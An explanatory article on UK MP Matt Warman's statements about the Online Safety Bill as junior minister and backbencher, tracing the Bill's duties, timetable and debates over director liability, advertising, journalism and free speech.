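# Matt Warman on the Online Safety Bill, as minister and backbencher

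## What was the Online Safety Bill, and what part did Matt Warman play in it?

The Online Safety Bill was UK legislation that placed legal duties on social media platforms, search engines and other websites to protect their users from harm. The government published a draft in May 2021 and introduced the Bill in the House of Commons in March 2022. It became law as the Online Safety Act on 26 October 2023 and is enforced by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Matt Warman, Conservative MP for Boston and Skegness from 2015 to 2024, was the junior minister responsible for online safety policy for about six and a half months in 2019 and early 2020, before a Bill existed. He never took the Bill through Parliament, but he later spoke about it as a backbencher, an MP who holds no government or opposition post.

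### Duties, services and penalties

The Bill grew out of an argument over whether social networks should owe their users a duty of care, much as the owner of a building owes one to visitors. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a trustee of the charitable foundation Carnegie UK, proposed this in 2018. They pointed to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, according to *Regulating online harms*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2022). Under such a duty, the law requires companies to reduce harm, a regulator enforces this, and each company decides how to do it. The internet lawyer Graham Smith objected that a building owner's duty covers injuries caused by what people do on the premises, not what they say there. This was a serious difficulty for a law that would deal largely with speech, and it is central to the later disputes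 over free expression.

The government took up the duty of care anyway, in the Online Harms White Paper of April 2019 (a white paper sets out laws the government plans to propose). The duty applied to a company's systems. Firms would need "appropriate systems and processes" to improve their users' safety, according to the government statement in the *Written Statements* (2020) of Hansard, Parliament's official record.

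The regime applied to services that carry content posted or shared by users, and to services that let users interact with one another. By December 2020 the government had added search engines. The rules covered companies based abroad if they served people in the UK. They did not cover internet service providers, tools that businesses use internally, or newspapers' own websites and the reader comments on them. In February 2020 ministers expected the regime to reach fewer than 5% of UK businesses; by December the estimate was under 3%, according to Woodhouse. Paid-for advertising was excluded until March 2022, when the government gave the largest platforms and search services a duty to prevent fraudulent adverts.

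A company's duties depended on the content and on who might see it. Every service had duties concerning illegal content. The government's guide to the law as passed, *Online Safety Act*, describes a list of priority offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud, that companies must act against before anyone complains. They must design their sites to make such material less likely to appear, and take it down when it does. They must also remove other illegal content that has an individual victim once they learn of it.

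The Act's duties to protect children go beyond the criminal law. A service that children are likely to use must keep them from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, even though adults may lawfully view all of these. It must also limit children's access to bullying, hateful content, serious violence and dangerous stunts according to their age.

The most contentious duties covered content seen by adults that was "legal but harmful", meaning that it broke no law but might hurt those who saw it. These duties applied only to "Category 1" companies, the largest platforms. Under the scheme described in *World-first online safety laws introduced in Parliament*, the government's announcement of March 2022, ministers would list the types of content and both Houses of Parliament would approve the list. Each company would then assess the risk on its own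 service, state in its terms how it would treat each type, and apply those terms consistently. It could leave the material up if it told users so. There was still a worry that companies would delete lawful posts to be safe, which the government itself gave as a reason for having Parliament settle the list. The government dropped these duties before the Bill passed, and the Act instead makes the largest platforms offer adults optional tools for filtering what they see.

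Private messages posed a separate problem because many services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the company carrying it cannot check its contents. The 2019 White Paper promised to treat private communication differently but did not set out how. The March 2022 Bill barred Ofcom from recommending automated monitoring tools for private messaging in its codes of practice. The Bill still covered messaging services, and a separate power lets Ofcom require technology against child sexual abuse material, including in private messages.

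If a company fails to comply, Ofcom can demand information, including on how algorithms select what users see, enter its offices and interview staff. It can also fine the company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In extreme cases, and with a court's agreement, it can require payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a site and internet providers to block it.

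Senior manager liability, which makes individual executives criminally liable for their company's failures, expanded between the draft Bill and the final Act. In the draft, it covered only failures to answer Ofcom's requests for information, and Ofcom could not use it for at least two years. The March 2022 version cut the delay to two months and added offences such as destroying evidence, with up to two years in prison. The Act as passed also covers managers who are at fault when a company does not comply with an Ofcom enforcement notice on certain child safety duties.

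The Bill also created new crimes for individuals, such as cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted sexual image). Carnegie UK Trust's *The Online Safety Bill* called the result "a long and complex Bill", and the additions help to explain why it took so long.

### From White Paper to Act

The bill received Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into an Act, four and a half years after the White Paper. The table lists Warman's posts alongside the main stages. The parliamentary dates from March 2022 onwards come from Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023*, a page on an independent website that republishes parliamentary records. The dates of his posts come from UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* and the government biography *Matt Warman*.

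| Date | Stage | Warman's position | Minister with the online safety brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | White Paper | Assistant government whip from 23 April | Margot James |
| 12 February 2020 | Initial government response | Junior minister | Matt Warman |
| December 2020 | Full government response | Junior minister | Caroline Dinenage |
| 12 May 2021 | Draft Bill | Junior minister | Caroline Dinenage |
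| 14 December 2021 | Joint Committee report | Backbencher | Chris Philp |
| 17 March 2022 | Introduction in the Commons | Backbencher | Chris Philp |
| 19 April 2022 | Second reading, the debate on principle | Backbencher | Chris Philp |
| 24 May to 28 June 2022 | Committee, line by line | Backbencher | Chris Philp |
| 12 July 2022 | Report stage, first day | Minister of state | Damian Collins |
| 5 December 2022 | Report stage, second day | Backbencher | Paul Scully |
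| 17 January 2023 | End of report stage; third reading | Backbencher | Paul Scully |
| 12 September 2023 | Final Commons debate, on Lords amendments | Backbencher | Paul Scully |
| 26 October 2023 | Royal Assent | Backbencher | Paul Scully |

The Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill (2021), a committee of MPs and peers chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, spent the second half of 2021 examining the draft. It called the Bill a "key step forward" but wanted its objectives made clear from the start. It also wanted each company to name a senior manager as "safety controller", who would be criminally liable for repeated and systemic failings.

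The Commons held one day of report stage on 12 July 2022, five days after Boris Johnson announced his resignation as prime minister, and did not return to the Bill until 5 December. MPs then sent parts of it back to committee for three more sittings before passing it in January 2023. The House of Lords then considered it until September.

### Who held the brief, and when

Warman was a technology journalist at the *Daily Telegraph* until his election in 2015. When he was appointed minister, ISPreview (2019), a trade site for the broadband industry, mentioned his past campaigns on broadband. It also reported "some duplication of responsibilities" in the new team at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), the ministry that ran online safety policy.

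Warman joined DCMS on 26 July 2019 as a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the lowest ministerial rank. The government's page for his first post, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Digital and Broadband)*, lists "Online Harms and Security" first among his duties. Margot James was the minister responsible for online safety when the White Paper came out, and the public consultation on it closed on 1 July, before Warman arrived. He therefore inherited a published plan and over 2,400 responses to it. A general election in December further reduced the time he had.

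The main product of those months was the initial response of 12 February 2020, in which the government said it was "minded" to appoint Ofcom as regulator. It went out in the name of the Secretary of State, Baroness Morgan. She sat in the Lords by then, so junior ministers answered for the department in the Commons.

Warman lost the brief almost at once. Johnson reshuffled his government on 13 February, and Caroline Dinenage (2020), the Conservative MP for Gosport, announced that her new job as minister of state, one rank above Warman's, included online harms. DCMS (2020) confirmed on 17 February that Dinenage was responsible for online harms and Warman for broadband, mobile coverage, the telecoms supply chain and cyber security. In *Witness Statement of Dame Caroline Dinenage*, her evidence to the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, Dinenage (2025) listed online harms among her responsibilities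 from February 2020 to September 2021. The government published its full response and the draft Bill during that period.

Warman began one passage of his Commons speech on 13 January 2022 with the words "When I was the Minister with responsibility for this matter" (Parallel Parliament, *Draft Online Safety Bill Report Debate*, 2022). He held that responsibility from 26 July 2019 until 13 February 2020, or 17 February at the latest. For the remaining nineteen months of his first spell in office, he worked on other things in the same department. The draft Bill dates from May 2021, so "this matter" can only mean the policy, not the text MPs had before them that day.

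Warman left the government on 16 September 2021. Chris Philp joined DCMS the next day, according to his government biography, *The Rt Hon Chris Philp MP*. Philp was the minister when the Bill entered the Commons. He resigned on 7 July 2022, one of many ministers whose resignations forced Johnson out.

Johnson filled the vacant posts for his last weeks in office, and Warman returned to DCMS that same day as a minister of state, a more senior rank than he had held before. He did not regain responsibility for online harms. The government page *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy* shows that it went to Collins, who had recently chaired the Joint Committee. Collins was the more junior minister, but he spoke for the government on the Bill on 12 July, as Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Corrections* (2022) records. Warman had replaced Julia Lopez, whose work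 covered media, data and digital infrastructure, and he appears to have taken on her duties. On 20 July, for example, he answered a debate on disability and gender in the media, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Disability and Gender Inclusivity in the Media* (2022).

Warman left office for the last time on 7 September 2022. Collins left on 27 October, and his successor, Paul Scully, took the Bill through its final stages. In the final Commons debate, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), Scully told MPs that the Bill was returning from the Lords "in great shape". By then, Warman was one of several Conservative backbenchers who had once held the brief.

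### Speaking as a minister and speaking as a backbencher

Under the British convention of collective responsibility, ministers may argue in private, but once the government has settled a policy, all of them, from the prime minister to the most junior, must defend it in public or resign. Civil servants also draft much of what ministers say in the Commons. When Warman told MPs in 2019 or early 2020 what the planned law would do, he was giving the government's position. He may well have agreed with all of it, but that can't be determined from what he said, including any reassurance he gave on free speech or encryption.

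By convention, a minister answers for his own brief and leaves colleagues to answer for theirs. If Warman said little about online safety between February 2020 and September 2021, or in the summer of 2022, that division of labour is enough to explain it, and it isn't evidence of reluctance.

Warman could speak more freely as a backbencher than as a minister, so his speech of January 2022 is better, though not perfect, evidence of what he thought. He was still subject to his party's whips, the MPs who keep discipline and tell colleagues how to vote, and had been one himself for three months in 2019. He was also discussing a policy he had helped to run, in front of the colleague who now ran it, and he was back in government within six months. He had reasons to be polite, so any doubts he raised probably deserve more weight than his praise.

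## What did he say as a minister that the law would do?

Warman first had to defend the planned law in October 2019, about three months into the job. Parliament had passed rules in the Digital Economy Act 2017 that would have made commercial pornography sites check that their visitors were adults, but the government had just abandoned them. Warman defended the decision in the Commons by pointing to the wider online harms law, which was still a White Paper but was supposed to protect children across much more of the internet.

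### The urgent question of February 2020

He gave MPs a longer account on 13 February 2020, the day after the government published its initial response to the White Paper consultation. Julian Knight, the Conservative chair of the Commons committee that scrutinised Warman's department, had asked an urgent question, which obliges a minister to come to the chamber that day. Warman opened his answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2020), with four points.

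On free speech, he said the law must not "inadvertently stifle legitimate debate", so it would make both companies and the regulator responsible for protecting users' rights. Companies would also have to be more open about what they removed, so that people could appeal. He then promised that companies would have to keep children away from age-inappropriate content and protect them from other harms. To reassure businesses, he said the duty of care would apply only to firms that let people share user-generated content, through comments or video for example, and he put these at about 5% of UK businesses. Lastly, he said the government was minded to appoint Ofcom as regulator. It had already chosen Ofcom to regulate video-sharing platforms under an EU directive, and he called that a "stepping stone" to the full regime.

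Warman's promises about children and about business conflict when applied to pornography. A site that publishes only its own videos has no user-generated content, so a duty limited to such content does not cover it. The draft Bill of May 2021 had this gap, which made it narrower on pornography than the unused 2017 rules that Warman had helped to drop. The draft would also have repealed those rules. According to the law firm Wiggin (2021), Lord Gilbert of Panteg, who chaired a House of Lords committee, raised both the gap and the repeal with the Culture Secretary. His committee thought the draft protected children less well than the 2017 rules.

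Damian Hinds, a former Education Secretary, asked whether, for lawful content, the law would cover only the promotion and glamorisation of self-harm and eating disorders, or also their "prevalence and normalisation", which he thought reached more people. Warman said these grey areas were the hardest to tackle and in some ways the most important. The law had to respect free speech, he said, but there was "no public good in the promotion of eating disorders". His answer dealt with promotion but not prevalence, which is harder to address because no single post need be harmful. The draft Online Safety Bill later made some provision for prevalence by allowing content to count as harmful because of how widely and quickly it spread, as well as what it contained.

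On enforcement, Warman agreed with Knight that "regulation without teeth is not a valuable form of regulation", but he did not specify any enforcement measures. He left Ofcom's powers and budget to talks with Ofcom. Knight had suggested paying for the regulator with a levy of 2% of companies' UK revenues, which Warman called "a very interesting suggestion". The draft Bill contained a more modest system of fees that would cover only Ofcom's costs.

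He was firmer when opposition MPs suggested that ministers had become more lenient towards executives. According to Global Partners Digital (2023), a human rights organisation, the government used its 2019 White Paper to ask for views on criminal sanctions for individual managers, while noting how hard it would be to specify which roles they should cover. John Nicolson of the Scottish National Party asked whether directors could still face prosecution over harmful content, or whether the idea had been dropped because of lobbying. Warman replied that "not a single word" of the response had been watered down at the request of tech companies. He said that director liability had been effective in financial services and that "nothing is off the table", but he did not commit the government to introducing it. When Labour's Kevin Brennan raised the same suspicion, Warman told him that he "could not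 be more wrong".

Chi Onwurah, replying for Labour, called the government's response "overdue, weak and ultimately ineffective" and asked many questions, including why it did not address algorithms, facial recognition and artificial intelligence. Warman said he would try to answer some of her points, and covered the timetable, Ofcom's resources and powers, the security of internet-connected devices such as doorbells, and relations with the EU. He did not mention algorithms, facial recognition or AI, and he did not answer her question about how anyone would check the way companies handled complaints.

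The omission was significant because Warman had just described a law about companies' systems, and the most important system on a large social network is the algorithm that chooses what people see. But it is weak evidence of evasion, since ministers often skip questions when they get a dozen at once. The draft Bill partly answered Onwurah by requiring companies to consider their algorithms when they assessed risk, and by treating material posted by outside bots as user-generated content.

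### The timetable he promised

Warman told MPs that the government would publish its full response in the spring of 2020 and introduce legislation in the same parliamentary session. He refused formal pre-legislative scrutiny, in which a committee examines a draft before the bill is introduced, because he said it would push the Bill into the next session. He said the government was "not content to introduce that kind of delay".

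He was more open to informal scrutiny by existing committees. Greg Clark, a former Business Secretary, reminded him that a committee had examined an energy price cap bill quickly, within a single session, and that the government had accepted all its recommendations. Warman promised to continue the conversation. The reshuffle in which he lost the brief was under way that day. He told Knight that he looked forward to working with Knight's committee, "I hope", and joked about putting his phone on speaker.

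The full response came in December 2020, not the spring. The draft Bill followed on 12 May 2021, one day after the Queen's Speech that opened the next session. Its last clause named the future law the "Online Safety Act 2021". Warman had said that scrutiny would be the reason for any delay beyond the session he had promised, but the Bill missed that session before scrutiny began. The Joint Committee then scrutinised the draft from July to December 2021, and the government introduced the Bill in March 2022, 25 months after Warman's statement.

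Warman is not much to blame for this. The pandemic reached Britain within weeks of his statement, and by then other ministers were running the policy. His argument against scrutiny was reasonable if the Bill was nearly ready, but in February 2020 the government had not settled Ofcom's powers or the sanctions companies would face, which suggests the Bill was not nearly ready.

### Standing in, 2020 and 2021

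Although he no longer held the brief, Warman spoke for the department in a debate on online harms on 19 November 2020. Parallel Parliament's *5G Network* (2020) includes the speech among his contributions that autumn. He told MPs that legislation would be "ready early next year", which was again too optimistic. He also made two statements about lawful content that are hard to reconcile. He said companies would set out what legal content they accepted, and the regulator would make sure they enforced those rules consistently. But he then said the networks would "no longer make the rules", because codes of practice would settle what was acceptable on subjects such as eating disorders and hate crime.

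For adults, the draft Bill followed the first statement, since it let the largest platforms choose their own terms. This fits another assurance in the same speech, that the government would not prevent adults from "accessing or posting legal content". Warman's example of action on lawful material was a voluntary agreement by Facebook, Twitter and Google that no company should profit from or promote anti-vaccine disinformation.

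In March 2021 Warman answered a debate on anonymous abuse (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2021). Several MPs wanted social networks to offer users a way to verify their identity. Warman saw benefits in this but listed people who need anonymity, including whistleblowers, activists under oppressive regimes and victims hiding from their abusers. He left the matter to Ofcom. He also made a free speech argument for regulation, saying that "a climate of fear creates a crisis for freedom of speech". On this view, a law that reduces abuse may leave more people able to speak.

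Encryption did not come up in the February 2020 exchange, the November speech or the answers he gave on his last day. It was an issue by then, because the draft Bill defined content to include anything communicated privately over an internet service. The draft exempted emails, text messages and one-to-one voice calls, but not messages sent through an app.

### His last day, 16 September 2021

Warman gave his final answers as a minister at the department's regular question time on the day he left the government. Nadine Dorries had become Culture Secretary the day before. Parallel Parliament records three exchanges on the draft Bill, each about a criticism of it.

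The Labour MP Stephen Timms said that people were losing their life savings to scam adverts, and that Boris Johnson had told a committee in July that tackling online fraud was one of the Bill's key objectives. Yet the draft did not cover paid-for adverts. Warman did not dispute this. He said that the Bill would deal with fraud in user-generated content, while a separate review, the online advertising programme, would consider every option for adverts, including legislation. He also said that he shared Timms's impatience.

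He described the draft Bill accurately. It expressly excluded paid-for advertisements. It also excluded financial harm from its definitions of harmful content, so a user's fraudulent post would come under the Bill only if it was illegal. Warman's answer matched the government's public explanation, quoted in Carnegie UK Trust's *What are the exclusions?*, that the Bill was about harm through user-generated content. He had also told Timms in February 2020 that he expected other legislation to pick up "economic harms". The government gave up this position six months after Warman's answer, when it added scam adverts to the Bill. By then Warman, too, had called for advertising to be regulated alongside other content.

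Jo Stevens, Labour's shadow Culture Secretary, asked why the government refused to make senior executives criminally liable when their actions "consistently and significantly put children at risk". She said such a regime already worked in financial services and in health and safety, so there must be a compelling reason not to copy it. Warman said the government would keep looking at all the options while the draft went through scrutiny, but that it would not necessarily be right to "copy and paste" a mechanism that worked in other industries into this one.

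In February 2020 he cited financial services as proof that director liability could work. Nineteen months later he dismissed the same comparison, without saying what made technology companies different. Both answers left open the option of director liability, so he did not contradict himself, but his emphasis had changed.

The draft Bill probably explains the change. Under it, Ofcom could require a company to name a senior manager when demanding information from the company. That manager would commit an offence if the company ignored the demand, gave false information or encrypted its answer so that Ofcom could not read it, unless the manager had taken all reasonable steps to prevent this. An executive whose decisions harmed children, but whose company answered Ofcom's demands honestly, would commit no offence. The government had settled on this narrow version and Warman had to defend it.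 Ministers widened the offence in January 2023, after nearly 50 backbenchers backed an amendment, according to vLex's *Online Safety Bill*.

### Who would decide what was harmful?

David Davis, a Conservative former cabinet minister, asked what assessment the government had made of "delegating the decision on what is harmful" to the platforms. Warman answered that the Bill "does not delegate that decision". He said it defined the harmful content that companies must address, and that the government would set out the categories later. Companies would have to protect children from anything that met the definition, and this would "clearly be directed by Government".

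Clauses 45 and 46 of the draft Bill, which define harmful content, support only part of this answer. Ministers would designate some types of content as harmful after consulting Ofcom, and both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the first list. Under each clause, other content would also count as harmful if the company had "reasonable grounds to believe" that it carried a material risk of significant physical or psychological harm to a child, or an adult, "of ordinary sensibilities".

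| Type of content | Who decides that it is harmful | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Children: "primary priority" | Ministers | Use systems designed to keep it from children of any age |
| Children: "priority" | Ministers | Protect the age groups that the company judges to be at risk |
| Children: anything else that meets the test | The company | Protect the age groups it judges to be at risk, and report the type to Ofcom |
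| Adults: "priority" | Ministers | State in its terms how it deals with the content, and apply them consistently |
| Adults: anything else that meets the test | The company | The same, for the types it has identified, and report them to Ofcom |

For undesignated content, the duties covered only the types that a company had found in its own risk assessment, so how much it had to do depended partly on how hard it looked for them. Graham Smith, the lawyer who had objected to the duty of care, argued on the media law blog Inforrm (2021) that the draft required companies to predict and seek out any number of hypothetical harms, and then deal with them.

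There is a case for Warman's answer, because businesses often apply legal tests they did not write. A shop judges whether its floor is slippery, for example, but the law requires it to protect customers from falls. The test in the draft was meant to be objective, and Ofcom could take action against a company that failed in its duties. But the comparison is weaker for speech, because people disagree far more about which lawful posts would seriously harm an ordinary adult than about whether a floor is slippery.

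Warman was right about the content that ministers would designate, although no list yet existed. He was wrong about the rest, where the draft left the decision to companies in the first instance. Davis had asked about harmful content in general, but Warman answered only in terms of children. For adults, companies had still more discretion. Carnegie UK Trust's *How is legal but harmful defined and addressed?* points out that even when ministers had designated a type of content, a platform only had to say how it would "deal with" it. The March 2022 Bill, with its list approved by Parliament, came closer than the draft to what Warman had described to Davis.

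## What did he say about the Bill after leaving office in 2021?

Warman made his one substantial speech on the Bill on 13 January 2022, four months after he left office. The Commons was debating the Joint Committee's report, and the Deputy Speaker limited MPs to five minutes each. Warman spoke for about five minutes, according to Hansard (2022), and raised half a dozen subjects, most of them in only two or three sentences, so we can't infer much about his views from what he left out. He praised the Committee's work but did not explicitly endorse or reject any of its recommendations.

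### The Christmas tree

Warman told Chris Philp, the minister, that he feared the Bill would become "the largest Christmas tree Bill in Parliament", parliamentary slang for a bill to which MPs and ministers keep adding measures. He also said that "we" risked presenting it as something that would "fix the entire internet". Each new measure adds to that risk, because it gives another group a reason to expect the Bill to solve its problem.

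He had some grounds for saying so. In that afternoon's debate, MPs raised doctored pictures of bodies, flashing images sent to people with epilepsy, videos of knives, anonymous abuse, software that makes fake nudes, and compensation for fraud victims. Caroline Dinenage, who spoke half an hour before Warman, called the Bill "almost five Bills in one" and regretted the "bad habit" of expecting it to fix everything wrong online. In early 2022 the chair of the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee told Philp that the legislation was "getting bigger almost by the minute".

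The Bill did get bigger between the draft and the version introduced in March 2022, which added new criminal offences and duties on commercial pornography sites. Lord Vaizey, a former technology minister, shared Warman's concern about expectations. In *We finally have an Online Safety Bill with real teeth*, he predicted that some people would wrongly believe that the internet's ills would disappear on the day the Bill passed.

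But Warman did not name anything he would remove from the Bill. In the same five minutes he supported a ban on cyber-flashing, regulation of advertising and a distinct status for journalism. He seems to have wanted ministers to claim less for the Bill, and there is little sign that he wanted it to cover less.

### Old crimes and new technology

Warman recalled having two "possibly conflicting" feelings as the minister responsible. The first was that what is illegal offline should be illegal online, which he called the "guiding and most important principle". On this view, much of the Bill was "simply a tidying up exercise". The second was that many existing laws needed less change than people thought, and that the police needed to take online crime more seriously.

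The first feeling implies a gap in the law, and the second implies a gap in enforcement. They conflict only if applied to the same offence. For example, a threat to kill was already a crime however it was made, while the law on unwanted sexual pictures was much less clear.

Warman gave the example of flashing. It was illegal in the real world, he said, so it was "absurd" that it might be legal online, and "we should not even be having that conversation". The Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse had just told the House that 76% of girls aged 12 to 18 reported receiving unsolicited penis images. She said that victims in England and Wales, unlike those in Scotland, had no effective route to a prosecution.

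Part of the reason is the wording of the older offence. Under section 66 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a person commits exposure if he intentionally exposes his genitals and intends that someone will see them and be caused alarm or distress. This wording fits exposure in person better than sending a photograph, which may be months old or show somebody else. The sender can also say that he meant it as flirtation.

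The Online Safety Act added a separate offence to the 2003 Act, as section 66A, which came into force on 31 January 2024. It covers sending someone a photograph or film of any person's genitals. The prosecution must prove either that the sender intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or that he was seeking sexual gratification and was reckless about causing them. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, the same as for exposure.

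Warman was right about the gap, but filling it took more than tidying up, because there was disagreement over what the offence should require. Hobhouse wanted it to depend on whether the recipient had consented, as in Texas, whatever the sender's motive. Parliament chose a test of motive instead, so a man who sends a picture only to amuse his friends may escape conviction.

Warman said that constituents too often found that their local police force treated online crime "fundamentally differently". He said the Home Office was "on board" with addressing this, but he offered no figures or proposals. Kevin Hollinrake, another Conservative, said later in the debate that fraud made up as much as 40% of all crime and that 85% of it involved the internet. The Bill could only partly address the policing problem, since it did not give forces more officers. This was probably Warman's most useful criticism,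 because no amendment to the companies' duties would fix the problem.

He took the same approach to another technology law, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which outlaws hacking. On 19 April 2022, the day of the Bill's second reading, he said in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, that he wanted better guidance and "minor legislative tweaking". He also said that "principles that apply offline can be applied online". The speech is on *Matt Warman*, a page of the political speech archive UKPOL.

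In June 2023 he opened a Commons debate on AI, reproduced in Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by arguing that existing law covered most of the challenges. He said Parliament should look for the loopholes, as it had with upskirting (photographing under someone's clothes), where voyeurism was already illegal but new technology had opened a gap. He mentioned AI-generated images of child abuse in the speech, but not the Online Safety Bill, which was then in the Lords.

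### Elected people and Mark Zuckerberg

Warman said he was "fundamentally optimistic" about the Bill because everyone now agreed that "it is only right that elected people regulate the public square", which included Facebook and Twitter. He said it could not be right for Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, to have more power than Philp or the prime ministers of many countries, and that the Bill went "a long way to fixing that".

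He did not favour regulation in general. Thirteen days later, in a telecoms debate that Parallel Parliament reproduces, he said that as a Conservative he would like regulation to be "as light touch as possible".

His argument is a good one for having a law, but it fits the draft Bill less well because the draft gave day-to-day power to Ofcom, an unelected regulator. Ministers would have had some control over Ofcom through a power to make it change its codes of practice to reflect government policy. Jeremy Wright, a former Culture Secretary, had attacked that power minutes earlier as a threat to Ofcom's independence. Warman did not say whether elected politicians should have that much control.

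Most political argument is lawful, so a company's rules for lawful content are the most important part of its control over a public square. The draft Bill took the least power away from Zuckerberg over these rules, since it let the largest platforms set their own terms for adults.

### Advertising and journalism

Warman said it was "plainly also right" to regulate advertising at the same time as other content. He said the government had never doubted this and that there was "some ambition to align the timetables of both of those pieces of work". He was still treating the Bill as separate from the review of online advertising that he had cited to Stephen Timms in September. The Joint Committee wanted the Bill itself to cover paid-for adverts. Its chair, Damian Collins, warned that a blanket exemption would give platforms a perverse incentive to promote scams more actively.

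Timms spoke straight after Warman and was scathing about the separate review. He said DCMS had announced in February 2019 that it was considering regulating online adverts, and that three years later there had been "no progress at all". If he was right, aligning the timetables could have meant either rushing the review or delaying the Bill.

The Bill the government introduced in March 2022 required the largest social media platforms to use proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering fraudulent adverts, minimise how long they stayed up, and take them down swiftly on learning of them. The largest search engines had a similar duty. An advert counted as fraudulent only if it amounted to one of a list of offences, such as fraud by false representation or offering financial services without authorisation. The government left other harmful advertising to the separate review and began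 consulting on it the same month. The Bill met Timms's main complaint but only partly met Warman's wish to regulate advertising and other content together.

Warman said people could "overthink who is a journalist in the modern world". He wanted "sensible progress" on whether Britain's self-regulated journalism should have a different status online, and he wanted Ofcom's work to reflect that status.

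The Act does give news publishers a special status. Their content is exempt from the platforms' safety duties. Before one of the largest platforms removes or restricts a recognised publisher's content, it must normally notify the publisher, give reasons and consider the reply. It can act first if leaving the content up might be unlawful. To be recognised, a publisher must, among other things, have news as its main purpose, exercise editorial control, follow a standards code and have a complaints procedure. The code can be the publisher's own, so if Warman meant members of an industry body when he said "self-regulated journalism", the Act's protection is wider than that.

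A broader duty covers journalistic content by anyone, including individual users. The largest platforms must take account of the importance of free expression when they moderate this content, and must provide a fast route for complaints.

Campaigners argued over this protection because it was hard to say who deserved it. Hope not Hate, which campaigns against the far right, called the clause on journalistic content a "loophole" in its *Online Safety Bill Report Stage Briefing* (2022) and asked MPs to remove it. In the January debate, Julian Knight had backed the Joint Committee's plan to protect content that was reasonably believed to be in the public interest, whoever published it. Under that plan, it would have mattered less who counted as a journalist, but someone would have had to judge what was in the public interest.

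### The free speech passage

Warman discussed free speech last and spent more time on it than on advertising or journalism. He said that Dinenage and former Culture Secretaries had wanted to protect "the primacy of free speech of the individual", but that this was difficult to embed in a Bill. Just as many people were hesitant about the Covid vaccine, "rightly or wrongly", he said, many were worried that the Bill would seriously restrict free speech online. "For me, that potentially has a chilling effect," he said, meaning that people might hold back from saying lawful things.

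It isn't quite clear what "that" refers to. He could have meant that the restrictions would chill speech, which would be a criticism of the Bill's contents. More likely he meant that the worry itself would, because he had just compared it to vaccine hesitancy and went on to ask for better communication. People who believe a law forbids them to say something may keep quiet even if it doesn't.

He asked Philp for reassurance but did not ask for a change to the text. "We need to communicate better", he said, and be clear that the government's commitment to free speech "runs like a golden thread through the Bill". Philp, who had little time, replied that the Bill would contain strong protections for free speech but that he could not say more about them.

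Better communication would help with only one kind of chilling effect. A company that deletes lawful posts because it fears a large fine will go on doing so however well the public understands the law. Collins suggested, more practically, that Ofcom should be able to intervene when companies removed content that had "every right to be there". The critics also wanted more than reassurance. The previous June, the free-expression group Index on Censorship (2021) had helped to publicise a campaign called "Legal to Say. Legal to Type." Its slogan is the converse of Warman's principle that what is illegal offline should be illegal online. He did not say that what is legal offline should be legal online, and only that principle would rule out duties on lawful content.

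Warman did not use the phrase "legal but harmful", although several other speakers did. Collins had opened the debate by explaining that his Committee wanted to remove clause 11 of the draft, which set out the duties on content harmful to adults, and to base the law on established offences. Warman neither supported nor opposed this change. His speech shows that he took public concern about free speech seriously and still wanted the Bill to pass, but not whether he wanted to drop the duties on lawful content or was satisfied with them.

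### The panacea remark and his later silence

Warman's next known comment on the Bill was a single sentence on 20 July 2022, when he answered a debate on disability and gender in the media as minister of state. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 20th July 2022* (2022) records him saying that online abuse of well-known women made it harder to keep them in the industry. He then said that the Bill sought to tackle some of this, but that "nobody in Government is naive enough" to pretend it would be a "panacea".

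This resembles his January warning as a backbencher that there was a risk of overselling the Bill, but he was now a minister and said that nobody in government was overselling it. Ministers had encouraged high hopes, since their stated aim was to make the UK the safest place in the world to be online. Still, his remark was an aside about one kind of abuse, and he was speaking for the government when he made it.

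Parallel Parliament lists no contribution by Warman at any of the Bill's Commons stages from April 2022 to January 2023. On 12 July, the first day of report stage, he was instead answering a Westminster Hall debate on the BBC's regional news as a minister. He was a backbencher on the other days.

Articles, interviews or constituency statements by Warman about the Bill from 2021 to 2023 are not easy to find outside Hansard, though local newspapers may hold some. The closest item on the UKPOL page is a comment he made as a minister in August 2021 about letting people prove their identity digitally when they start a job, move house or shop online. He did not mention social media or online abuse. It is unclear whether he has commented on the Act since it passed.

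## How did his position compare with the government's and other Conservatives'?

There is no sign that Warman opposed the government on any part of the Bill. But the government changed its position while he was silent. In 2022 and 2023 it abandoned the duties on content harmful to adults, gave way on senior managers, and kept its power over encrypted messages while playing down what the power could do. Other Conservatives argued about all of this in public.

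### Legal but harmful content

Nadine Dorries, the Culture Secretary, defended the Bill's duties to protect adults when she opened the second reading debate in April 2022 (reproduced on Parallel Parliament). She said ministers would not draw up "an arbitrary list" but would focus on some of the worst behaviour, such as encouraging people into suicide chatrooms. The largest platforms' terms already banned nearly all such material, because advertisers would not pay to appear beside it, and the Bill would require the platforms to enforce those terms.

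She also presented the Bill as a defence of free speech. She said technology executives in California already decided who could speak, and did so inconsistently, since Twitter had banned an American president but not the Taliban. The Bill would give users a right to appeal when a company took down their posts. Warman had made a similar argument three months earlier about Mark Zuckerberg's power.

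Dorries sometimes made the duties sound stricter than they were. She told the Conservative MP John Hayes that ministers would list "offences that will be legal but harmful", a contradiction because an offence is illegal by definition. A listener could reasonably have thought the government meant to ban lawful posts.

David Davis and Adam Afriyie were among the Conservatives who objected to the duties. The objectors' main argument was that companies would delete lawful posts for fear of fines. Davis had already asked Warman in 2021 why platforms should decide what was harmful.

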